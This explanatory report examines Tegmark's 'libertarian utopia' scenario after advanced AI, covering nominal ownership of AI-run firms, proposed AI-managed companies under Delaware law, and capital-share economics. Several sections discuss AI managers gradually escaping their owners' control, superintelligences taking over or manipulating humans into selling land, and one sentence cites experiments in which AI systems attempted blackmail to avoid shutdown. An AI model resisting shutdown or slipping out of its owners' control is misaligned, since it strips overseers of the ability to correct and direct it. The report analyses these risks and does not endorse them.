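# Libertarian utopia after advanced AI: keeping property while losing control of production

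## The scenario and where it came from

Libertarian utopia is a scenario for the world after advanced artificial intelligence in which ordinary humans, technologically enhanced humans and machines far more intelligent than either live peacefully side by side because they all respect private property. The physicist Max Tegmark named the scenario and described it at length in *Life 3.0* (2017), as the first of twelve possible futures. Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), a short guide to the book for the Future of Life Institute, summarizes the scenario in one line, in which the parties coexist peacefully "thanks to property rights."

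People in this scenario live on what they own, so they do not need to work, and they do not run the economy. Other writers have described versions of much the same outcome, including some in which humans still legally own nearly everything. The debate since then has been about whether any of these versions could last.

In this report, labour means human work, and capital means everything else that production uses. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. The productive base is the machines, computing power, energy, land and know-how behind most goods and services. A property right is a claim, binding on others, to use a thing, keep other people off it and sell it. A rentier is someone who lives on income from property rather than from work. A superintelligence is roughly what the mathematician Irving Good in 1965 called an ultraintelligent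 machine, one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.

### Three zones and one rule

Tegmark divides the Earth into three kinds of territory, different enough to tell apart on satellite footage. The machine zones are enormous robot-run factories and computing centres with no biological life. They house the superintelligent AIs and nearly all the world's computation. In the mixed zones, computers, robots, humans and hybrids mingle. Many of the humans have rebuilt their bodies with machine parts (cyborgs) or copied their minds into software (uploads). Most minds have no permanent body, and the size of the population keeps changing because they can duplicate themselves or merge. The human-only zones ban enhanced organisms and machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. Life there looks like life today with better medicine and very little poverty.

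In the original scenario, only a small fraction of humans choose the human-only zones, and many humans are enhanced. Most of the later debate, however, concerns unenhanced people living on their property.

The AIs own most of the machine zones, and nobody else has the power to challenge them. They have agreed on a system of government whose only rule is to protect private property, including that of humans and all other intelligent beings. This rule allowed humans to create the human-only zones. Early on, groups of humans banded together and forbade anyone in their territory to sell property to non-humans. The inhabitants of each zone therefore chose this restriction themselves, and it will last as long as they want it to.

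Tegmark describes a wealth gap far larger than the one between Bill Gates and a homeless beggar. He does not think this hurts the people in the human-only zones, because their economy has little to do with the machines'. They trade with one another, occasionally copy a technology they can understand, and live better than most people do now. He compares them to the Amish, whose standard of living did not fall when their neighbours got rich.

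The two economies meet in the mixed zones, where land is the only human property the machines buy. Land there becomes astronomically expensive relative to everything else. Most human landowners sell a small piece to AIs in return for a basic income guaranteed forever to themselves, their children and their uploads. Tegmark gives no figures, but a buyer who earns a yearly return of *r* can pay an income of *y* forever by investing *y/r* today. At 5 percent, $60,000 a year requires $1.2 million. If AIs bid the price of land high enough, a small part of a garden would sell for that much.

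The bargain may be less secure than it first appears, because the seller gives up land for a promise of payment that no human court could enforce. The offer is also open only to people who had land to sell. It is unclear what the landless would live on, and Tegmark concedes that some people in the human and mixed zones could end up in squalor or indentured servitude, since a system whose only principle is property does nothing to prevent it.

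### Tegmark's own doubts

None of this was a forecast. Tegmark followed the description with reasons why it might never happen, and three of them concern property directly:

- Would a balance of power among many superintelligences last?
- Why would they respect the property of humans they do not need?
- If they did respect it, could they still talk people into selling?

Whether a balance of power is likely depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, the machines' abilities double in hours or days, while a slow takeoff lasts years or decades. The speed depends a good deal on whether each improvement needs only new software, which a machine can write in minutes, or new hardware, which someone has to build. Tegmark expects a fast takeoff to end with a single power in charge, and a slow one to leave many fairly independent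 players. Libertarian utopia has many competing superintelligences, so it fits a slow takeoff. Even then, he sees no obvious reason for the balance to hold over millennia. The AIs might merge, or the smartest one might take over.

Tegmark is blunter about whether AIs would respect human property. He argues that machines can do all human work better and more cheaply, so they have no need to keep humans around. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had guessed that AIs would protect people out of respect for their creators. Tegmark replies that gratitude is a human trait we shouldn't expect in machines by default, and that even humans aren't very grateful to the genes that created them, since those genes built us to reproduce and we use birth control. This is a fairly good argument against relying on gratitude, but it doesn't address the possibility that AIs would respect human property for selfish reasons,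 because they want property rules to protect their own holdings from each other.

Unlike the other worries, the worry about selling involves no breach of the rule. Superintelligent persuaders could offer people a life of luxury in return for their land. In the human-only zones, where neighbours have forbidden such sales, they could encourage people to campaign for lifting the ban. Even a committed opponent of technology might want to sell a field to save a sick child. Humans would end up with less and less of the Earth, though every sale would be voluntary. Tegmark adds that educated, entertained and busy people may have too few children, which could end the human population in a few millennia even if machines didn't interfere.

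He also says the enhanced humans of the mixed zones may never exist if superintelligent machines arrive before anyone learns to make cyborgs and uploads, which he says most AI researchers expect. Later writers on property have mostly left this doubt aside, which is reasonable because they are concerned with people who remain unenhanced.

### Retirement as the model

The idea that people might live as owners among machines that do all the work is older than the name "libertarian utopia". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to it through a puzzle about money in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He supposed that robots take over farming and manufacturing while humans earn their living by providing services to one another. Service workers today depend on customers who earn their pay in the primary industries, but robots wouldn't buy services such as haircuts. Money would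 flow into the robot industries and stop coming back, until in the extreme case the warehouses were full of necessities that nobody could afford.

A stockholder collects dividends whether or not any human works at the firm, so owners could go on spending after the last employee had left. But everyone else would then live by selling services to a minority of hereditary capitalists, much as tradesmen once lived around a lord's estate, and Moravec did not believe voters would accept this. He discussed an alternative from James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards and had proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Another option was to tax the robot companies and pay the money out through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Moravec supported this tax plan for years. An archive of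 predictions at Elon University has him repeating it to *Wired* in 1995, and in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* he told Blair that he saw "no alternative but retirement."

Moravec's scheme is not libertarian. Companies own property and make contracts, but ordinary people get their income from taxes, and he says outright that the main job of voters will be to protect their retirement benefits. Only humans can ever vote. He would also write corporate law into the software of the robot companies, including clauses that make law-abiding companies act together against any outlaw, by withholding services or by force. A machine built this way would have no motive to cheat. The whole scheme depends on machines that do what their makers or users intend, which researchers now call aligned AI. Taxation also has an economic limit, because a community that taxed too heavily would drive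 the companies elsewhere and lose its revenue.

Moravec also has a counterpart to Tegmark's zones. Anyone who wants to grow far beyond biological limits must give up the vote, the subsidised income, the protection of the robot police and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they get a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

His evidence that people would like such a life is the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do the work robots would do and citizens live on oil income. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of his later book *Robot* (1999), repeats the comparison with approval. The Gulf states are decent evidence that a population can live contentedly on income it did not work for, but much weaker evidence that it would keep that income in a world run by robots, because Gulf citizens control the state and its police, and their guest workers are not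 cleverer than they are. People also have less control in *Robot*. According to *Robots* (The Futurist, 1999), superhuman intelligences in that book govern fully automated corporations that are "owned only nominally by people."

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a version of the scenario in which humans still retire but there is no tax office. In 2009 he wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias that he had asked his students what sort of robots they wanted. Most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easily killed. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts were mostly content with powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the bigger picture.

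He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. They would want company they like, cheap goods, buyers for their skills, and some assurance that nobody would rob or kill them. They would not look for a nation of sickly, dim people so that they could feel superior, or choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Buyers for their skills would matter less if they were retiring, and once robots are vastly more capable than people, everyone is in the retiree's position. People then need the robots to obey the law well enough to leave human property alone. In so rich a world, the income from that property should buy a comfortable place, if not a central one.

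The hopeful conclusion in Overcoming Bias holds only if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law that they use among themselves. If they had a separate law for humans, their need for law among themselves would not protect us. A reader objected under the post that if engineers can build robots to value obeying the law, they have no reason to leave out other values, such as non-violence. That seems right for robots built that way, but a law can also bind robots that obey only because they would lose too much by breaking it. This kind of obedience makes the proposal interesting because it does not require anyone to have solved the problem of giving machines good values.

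*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) describes in more detail what retirement would involve. Once robots do nearly all jobs, human income has to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate. Hanson thought the economy might then double every month, instead of about every fifteen years as it does today, and that asset values would roughly keep pace. At that rate, $1,000 left invested for a year would double twelve times and become about $4 million. This growth would not help people who own nothing, and Hanson says that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

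The same essay has a variant in which the workers are "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. The ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, while humans hold most of the rest of the planet and live on their investments in the em economy. The ems could easily buy that land too, but Hanson expects that they would not care enough to do so. In Tegmark's scenario, AIs pay fortunes for human land. Neither author has much evidence about how much ems or AIs would want land, but their demand would determine whether an ordinary plot could provide its owner with an income or only a place to live.

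### Three versions of the idea

Tegmark, Moravec and Hanson all expect people to live as rentiers of some kind, but they disagree about who owns the machines. Later writers have added another possibility.

Version (a) is the libertarian utopia proper. AIs own the productive base, including the factories and data centres, and humans have no claim on it. Humans keep their homes and land, and perhaps have an income from land they sold.

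In version (b), people own the productive base on paper and AIs run it. This is nominal ownership, in which the law recognises the owners but they have no practical ability to decide how their assets are used. Effective control is that practical ability, whoever holds the title. Beren (2024) gives the fullest account in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. In this account, humanity begins a slow takeoff as a rentier class that owns all the capital. The AI systems managing the companies are faster than the shareholders, better informed and hard for outsiders to follow, so they gradually gain far more practical power, and the shareholders remain owners in name only.

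The word "rentier" doesn't quite fit the humans of version (b). Moreno Zacares's *Euphoria of the Rentier* quotes the geographer Brett Christophers, who defines rent as payment received "purely by virtue of controlling something valuable." These humans would be paid for holding legal title while something else controlled the property, which raises the question of why the payments would continue.

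In version (c), a few people own the productive base and the rest own little. Trammell argues that once machines can fully replace human work, nearly everything will end up belonging to those who were richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Within that group, it would go to those who save the most and invest for the longest term. Many people would start with no stake, since about a quarter of Americans today have no wealth or owe more than they own. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the prospect of a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the resources of the cosmos. Those without capital might not be poor, though. The post quotes another blogger's best case, a "much richer Norway" in which everybody lives well but nobody without capital can affect anything.

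| Version | Who holds the title to the productive base | Who decides how it runs | What most people live on | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | AIs | AIs | Their own land, or payments for land they sold | Tegmark |
| (b) | Humans | AIs, in practice | Dividends, or taxes on automated companies | The Futurist on *Robot*; Beren |
| (c) | A few humans | Those few, if their AIs obey them | Taxes, gifts or small holdings | Trammell; Astral Codex Ten |

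Moravec's 1993 essay fits none of the rows neatly. It is closest to version (b), but humans keep a good deal of effective control. Machines make the daily decisions, while voters can tax the companies, punish them and intervene directly in their software.

The versions can also overlap, and one can turn into another. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the case for humanity's economic disempowerment unconvincing, arguing that humans will by default keep owning capital and earning a large income from it. A parenthesis in the same sentence narrows "humans" to a small fraction of them, so it is offering version (c) as reassurance about version (b). Beren expects AIs that begin as managers to build up capital of their own until their holdings outgrow those of their former owners, which would move version (b) towards version (a). Humans might be richer than anyone alive today while this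 happened.

Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, makes a similar objection to version (c). He accepts that extreme inequality among humans follows from the premises, but questions the premise that humans would keep the capital, or control of the future, once AIs and robots multiply without limit and substitute perfectly for human work. Which remedies make sense also depends on the version. A steep tax on capital is an obvious answer to version (c), where the owners are people subject to a government. In version (a), the owners are AIs whose only law is the protection of property, and no one is in a position to tax them.

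## Owning a thing and controlling it

Humans can own machines that AIs run, as they do in version (b), because ownership is a set of rights, and different parties can hold different ones.

The owner of a flat has the right to live in it, collect rent on it, sell it and keep strangers out. She also has the right to decide anything that laws and contracts leave open. If the lease doesn't cover knocking through a wall, the tenant has to ask her. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built their 1986 theory of ownership on this last right, which they called residual control, because no contract can cover everything that might come up.

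Landlords often split these rights. A landlord gives up the use of her flat, and most of her power to keep people out of it, in return for rent. If she then hires an agent to handle everything, he makes most of the residual decisions. She keeps the rent and the right to sell, though she may not have seen the flat in years.

Nominal ownership is the extreme case, in which someone else decides who uses the asset, who is kept off it and what happens when something unexpected comes up. A nominal owner can still receive income from the asset and sell it, and so can be very rich.

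Some owners sign their powers away, as the landlord did. Others keep all their legal powers but become unable to use them. For example, a shareholder may still have a vote but be unable to tell, even with a 400-page report, which proposal would be good for the company. Version (b) is mostly a worry about this second kind of loss, which is harder to notice because the legal documents stay the same.

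### Why owners lose track of managers

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the owner) relies on an agent (the manager) who knows more about the work and may want something different. The owner's ignorance does little damage if the manager wants what she wants, and she can correct a manager with different goals if she sees everything he does. But when he knows more and also wants something different, she cannot tell whether poor results are his fault or due to circumstances outside his control, so she doesn't know what to order him to do differently.

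Owners give managers discretion because tight instructions are costly and nobody can write rules for thousands of contingencies. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a specific price, who misses the saving if the market falls. A better rule would be to buy at the lowest price, but then the supplier might be unreliable or in trouble with regulators.

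Having many owners makes the problem worse. Suppose someone has $10,000 in a company worth $1 trillion, and she could raise its value by 1 percent, or $10 billion, by scrutinizing it carefully for a year. Her share of the gain would be $100, so she won't do it, and neither will the other small shareholders. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the classic statement of the separation of ownership and control, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that shareholders in large American companies had become so numerous and scattered that the managers, who owned little of the stock, were in charge.

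Beren Millidge's 2024 essay, the fullest account of version (b), extends the argument to AI. He argues that investors already have little say over the companies they own, because managers focus on one firm while investors spread their attention over many, and because outsiders cannot follow a firm's internal workings. Shareholders mostly manage to prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would weaken investors' control further because they would be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with one another, and would work in new parts of the economy that human investors understand least. Millidge concludes that humans could pass the point of no return while they still owned most of the capital.

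Millidge's argument is a good one about who makes the decisions, but to show harm it also needs the other half of the principal-agent problem, which is that the managers want something different from the owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) provides some support for this. It notes that an AI pursues a task as it understands it, with goals that come from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls the mixture. It also cites experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct economic reason to build agents with independent aims. He expects such agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or firms that grant a bit more autonomy each year because it is profitable.

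Automation could also give owners more control. Fagan argues that when a machine can compute the right decision, the owner has less need for a manager with discretion. The owner can write the rule into the company's charter and have a machine apply it, and such a machine is easier to direct than any human executive. But Fagan also observes that no corporation today has eliminated managerial discretion, because circumstances change in unforeseen ways. The AIs in Millidge's essay are valuable because they handle such surprises, so their owners would have to give them discretion.

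Owners could also hire their own AIs to watch the managers. Millidge gives this little attention, but it seems to me the most promising reply to him, since a watcher as fast as the manager removes most of the gap in speed and information. It would work less well if both ran on the same model and shared its faults.

### People who own without control today

Many people already live on assets they don't run. In a trust, the trustee holds legal title to the assets, manages them and decides when to sell them, while the beneficiary receives payments. That income can still last for decades, because courts require trustees to act in the beneficiary's interest and can remove those who don't. Fagan expects managers of highly automated companies to become more like trustees, with legal scrutiny shifting from their business judgment toward how well they protect the property.

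An investor in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, has less control over those companies than an ordinary shareholder. The fund holds shares in hundreds of firms, and its manager usually casts the votes. The investor still receives the dividends and gains, less a fee, and can sell her stake on any trading day.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has separated income from control more explicitly. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock. The table combines their terms with details from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

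| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | None |
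| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Class F share gives the founders control but pays no income. Class N shareholders receive income and have almost no control. Class A resembles ordinary stock, but Anthropic told buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes then follow the split among Class A holders. The Class F share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

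A buyer therefore has almost none of the residual decisions, and a weaker claim on income than usual. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends." Without dividends, an ordinary shareholder can profit only by selling the shares for more than she paid.

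None of this put investors off. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed the offering, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with more than one class of stock did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. Founders with the best prospects are probably the ones who can insist on keeping control, so the figures don't show that taking away votes makes investors richer. But they do show that investors can still earn income without control when humans run the company and ordinary courts enforce shareholders' rights.

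### What the law allows in 2026

An AI cannot own anything in its own name under American law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that the law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, meaning entities with rights and duties of their own. By September 2026, legislators in 12 states had introduced bills to bar any future recognition, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted theirs.

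AI was something of an afterthought in the early laws denying personhood to nonhumans. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that the sponsor of Idaho's 2022 law warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in AI, land, weather, plants or astronomical objects. More recent bills target AI specifically. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

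These bans matter less for control than they might seem to, because a company is already a legal person. It can own factories and data centres while humans own its shares, and an AI can make its decisions without owning any of it. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws leave open whether something that is not a person may run a corporation.

Other rules make this harder. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires a corporation's directors to be human. A human must therefore sign off on decisions, though a board could follow an AI's advice every time. Limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible. John Nay, who now runs the compliance-software firm Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that several states already have no clear legal bar to a company run by an AI. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez,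 told a state commission that an AI probably couldn't form an LLC because the process has various "human touches" built in, Government Technology reported.

Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay have since proposed a way to do it openly. Their commentary for Fortune (2026) describes an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent in charge of its daily business. The agent could direct the company to buy and sell property, take on debts and go to court. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a June draft from the Delaware General Assembly, separates ownership from management. A single "member", either a person or a Delaware company, has the right to the profits and to any assets the company pays out. The "manager" is the AI agent, which the draft defines as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention."

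Humans would keep one large power, which is to stop the business. An applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent, and the secretary of state could order the company dissolved, including for conduct contrary to public policy. The programme would last 30 months, with each test limited to 24. The member of an AIC would therefore have more control than the humans of version (b), but it is mainly this power to stop the business, which falls far short of being able to direct it.

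Delaware hasn't adopted any of this. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on November 19 that nobody in the legislature had yet introduced the draft, which would exempt many of the companies' records from public disclosure. Several states recognise businesses that people govern through blockchain software, but Quinn singles out Delaware's plan because it lets AI agents be managers. Quinn also describes a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna already sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff.

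The proposal's supporters argue that AIs will do business anyway, and that a registered company gives everyone else something to sue, tax and switch off. This argument has some merit, but according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026), the people making it include Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the programme, and Nay, whose firm is leading the work on its framework.

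Other states are moving the opposite way. A Missouri bill would bar AIs from holding title to any property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). If it passed, it would rule out both AI ownership and the AIC, but a human manager could still do whatever an AI recommended.

Scholars disagree about the right approach. Arbel and colleagues propose "A-corps", companies that humans must own and AIs run. Each action by the company would need a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a chief AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Courts could then trace a harmful act to an identifiable owner. They could also fine the company, and its AIs would behave carefully to avoid losing money and computing power, which they need for almost any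 goal.

The incentive works because the AI managers treat the company's resources as a means to their own goals. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, an A-corp's goals will generally match those of its top AI managers. That may help keep AIs within the law, and others have proposed AI rights for similar reasons. But it would make ownership close to nominal, because the registered owners would own a company that pursues someone else's goals.

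Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that legal personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They recommend, among other measures, control by natural persons and registration with decisions that humans can read. Readable decisions would help with the information gap if people have time to read them.

Title can also disappear altogether. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them out, collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. If the record of who owns it were lost, it would carry on as before. An owner might even want to give up title. Fagan cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why anyone would own an AI and pay taxes on it when they could program it to do their bidding and then renounce ownership. That person would keep the benefits without the title, which is roughly the reverse of nominal ownership.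 Fagan proposes that an AI with no traceable owner should go to the first party that gains access to it and takes custody, with a bounty if nobody finds that worth doing.

### Selling, suing and dismissing

Owners may not need day-to-day control if they can protect themselves from bad managers in other ways. For most of a century, shareholders have lived with the separation of ownership from control that Berle and Means described, and many have done very well. They can sell the shares of a badly run company, sue managers who cheat them, or vote the managers out. Version (b) would be comfortable for owners if those remedies also worked against AI managers, but each remedy depends on conditions that AI could change.

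Selling is the easiest option, and for an ordinary Anthropic shareholder it may be the only one that matters. It works for an individual owner if she sells before others learn what is wrong, or if the buyer can fix it, but it doesn't work for humans as a group. If every large company has AI managers whose decisions shareholders can't understand, an investor who sells one stock to buy another has the same problem with the new one. If people sell to AIs instead, they move from version (b) to version (a).

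Shareholders can also restrain managers by threatening to sell their shares, because a low share price makes it harder to raise money and easier for a buyer to take over the company and replace them. Managers have less to fear from investors if the company pays for its own growth. Anthropic's founders don't have to worry about a hostile buyer while the Class F share exists, because all the Class A stock together carries at most 49.9 percent of the vote.

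To sue, an owner must notice the harm, find a defendant who can pay, and have a court whose orders will be carried out. Small shareholders can have trouble even starting a lawsuit. SoftwareSeni describes a Delaware rule under which shareholders need 2 percent of a public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its stock, to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and purpose. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 Anthropic shares.

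The Delaware draft would make some lawsuits easier by presuming that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. It would also require an AIC to have enough capital to pay its debts. But these rules mostly help customers and creditors. If the agent wastes the member's money, the member already bears the company's losses, and the agent has no assets of its own with which to pay.

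Even outsiders might struggle to collect what an AI entity owes them. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split a business into many of them, each with very little money. Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital would then achieve little. Many of the entities would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm across all of them at once.

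The remaining remedy is dismissal, which matters most when the manager is an AI with no assets to seize. Human shareholders already often find it hard to dismiss managers. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors they may have difficulty replacing its directors and managers. A trust elects most of the board, though in Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule it. In May, before the filing, the Harvard law professor Fried (2026) and a co-author described an earlier safeguard, a "kill switch" that let a super-majority of investors remove the trust. They thought it made sense because at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the one precedent they found, guardians with power over the investors had harmed them and set back the mission.

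To dismiss an AI manager, the owners need the legal authority and a working off switch. They also need a replacement and some sign that the manager is failing them, which the principal-agent problem makes hard to see. If the only replacements are copies of the same model, dismissal changes little. If no human understands the business any longer, dismissing the manager may stop the income the owners were trying to protect. Delaware's draft asks applicants for a plan to wind the business down and meet its obligations if the test ends early, but an owner who depends on the business for income would need a plan to keep it open.

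## Why income moves to the owners of machines

How well people can live on their property depends partly on the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. Trammell notes that in rich countries this share has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent. In 1939 the economist John Maynard Keynes called this stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. Standard models of automation predict that the share will approach 100 percent once machines can do everything people can.

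### Hammers and hands

If machines need people to run them, each extra machine adds less than the one before, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. The return on machines therefore falls as their number grows, while wages rise because each worker has more equipment to use. But if a machine can do the whole job alone, the hundredth one may be nearly as useful as the first.

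The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace workers. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example: wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is about 2.

According to Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, firms respond to a fall in the relative price of capital by using proportionally more of it, so the split of income stays the same. Above 1, the quantity of capital grows faster than its relative price falls, and the owners' share rises. Below 1, the price falls faster than the quantity grows, and the owners' share falls.

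The standard formula assumes that competition pays each worker and each machine what one more of them would add to output:

capital share = aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here K is capital, L is labour and s is the elasticity. The number a is the capital share when K and L both equal 1. Suppose a is one third, labour stays at 1, and capital grows from 1 to 100.

If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and K^r is 1/100. The top of the fraction is about 0.0033 and the bottom is 0.67, so the capital share is about 0.5 percent. If s is 2, then r is one half and K^r is 10. The top is 3.33 and the bottom is 4, so the capital share is 83 percent. The table adds two other cases and a halfway point, and its last column gives the wage the model implies.

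| Elasticity | Capital share at K = 1 | At K = 10 | At K = 100 | Wage at K = 100, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 83% | 4 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 33% | 83% | 98% | Unchanged |

In the first row, the owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn about 2 percent of what they used to. Trammell compares them to the owners of oases in a desert. Any one of them can get richer by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income collapses and everyone else benefits.

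The last column shows that workers can lose most of their share of income without getting poorer. With an elasticity of 2, the wage quadruples, but labour's share falls from 67 to 17 percent because output grows sixteenfold. Even if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage stays the same while the economy grows to 34 times its original size. But the formula leaves out land and energy, and demand from machines could raise the price of both.

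### Piketty's past and Piketty's future

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a large war or heavy redistribution interrupts it. The rich save more of their income and earn better returns. From 1980 to 2010, for instance, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

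Concentrated ownership doesn't make incomes very unequal unless the thing owned brings in a lot of income. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, and this has almost no effect on inequality. Piketty's argument therefore depends on capital's share of income rising as the rich accumulate capital. This happens only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, as he believed it had been for centuries.

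In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about this, but that AI would probably make him right. As evidence about the past, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates, from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They also note that among countries using the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, which is consistent with the first row of the table.

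Inventors also mostly try to save labour. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same job, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. Inventors' focus on saving workers' time suggests that workers are the bottleneck. If they weren't, machines could already multiply without them, and each improvement in technology would permanently speed up growth. Rich economies have instead grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

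Piketty's main evidence on the other side is that in the mid-twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped when it should have risen. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that the anomaly disappears when he adjusts for depreciation and the price of capital goods and leaves out housing, which doesn't need workers the way a factory does.

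The case against Piketty on the past is strong because very different methods support it. It is a much weaker guide to the future, since the estimates all come from economies whose machines could not do most human work. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to change under full automation, by which they mean that machines are plentiful and can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Some people might still work, perhaps for high wages, but nothing important would depend on their work.

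AI that falls short of this could instead raise labour's share of income. If it made most things cheap but still needed people for a few important tasks, demand for those people would be very high.

### Who would own the machines

If most income comes from capital, the distribution of income will look more and more like the distribution of capital, which is much less equal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest Gini coefficient for income ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

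| Americans, ranked by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares held by US households, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Many of them own homes, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. But an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots, computers or energy. Land might eventually become valuable as a place to put solar panels and factories, but there is very little of it under a typical house. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Having so little land is a problem for homeowners who hope to live like the landowners in Tegmark's mixed zones.

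Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95 even if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. If people save different fractions, inequality can keep growing. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and earn 10 percent a year, but one reinvests 80 percent of her income and the other reinvests half of his. After a century, she is about 17 times as rich as he is. If machines multiply fast enough for capital to earn 100 percent a year, the same gap opens in about 15 years.

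The people who build the largest fortunes need not be today's rich, but they would have to save heavily and take the right amount of risk. Today, accumulating capital raises wages and lowers returns, which limits how large such fortunes grow, but full automation would remove that limit.

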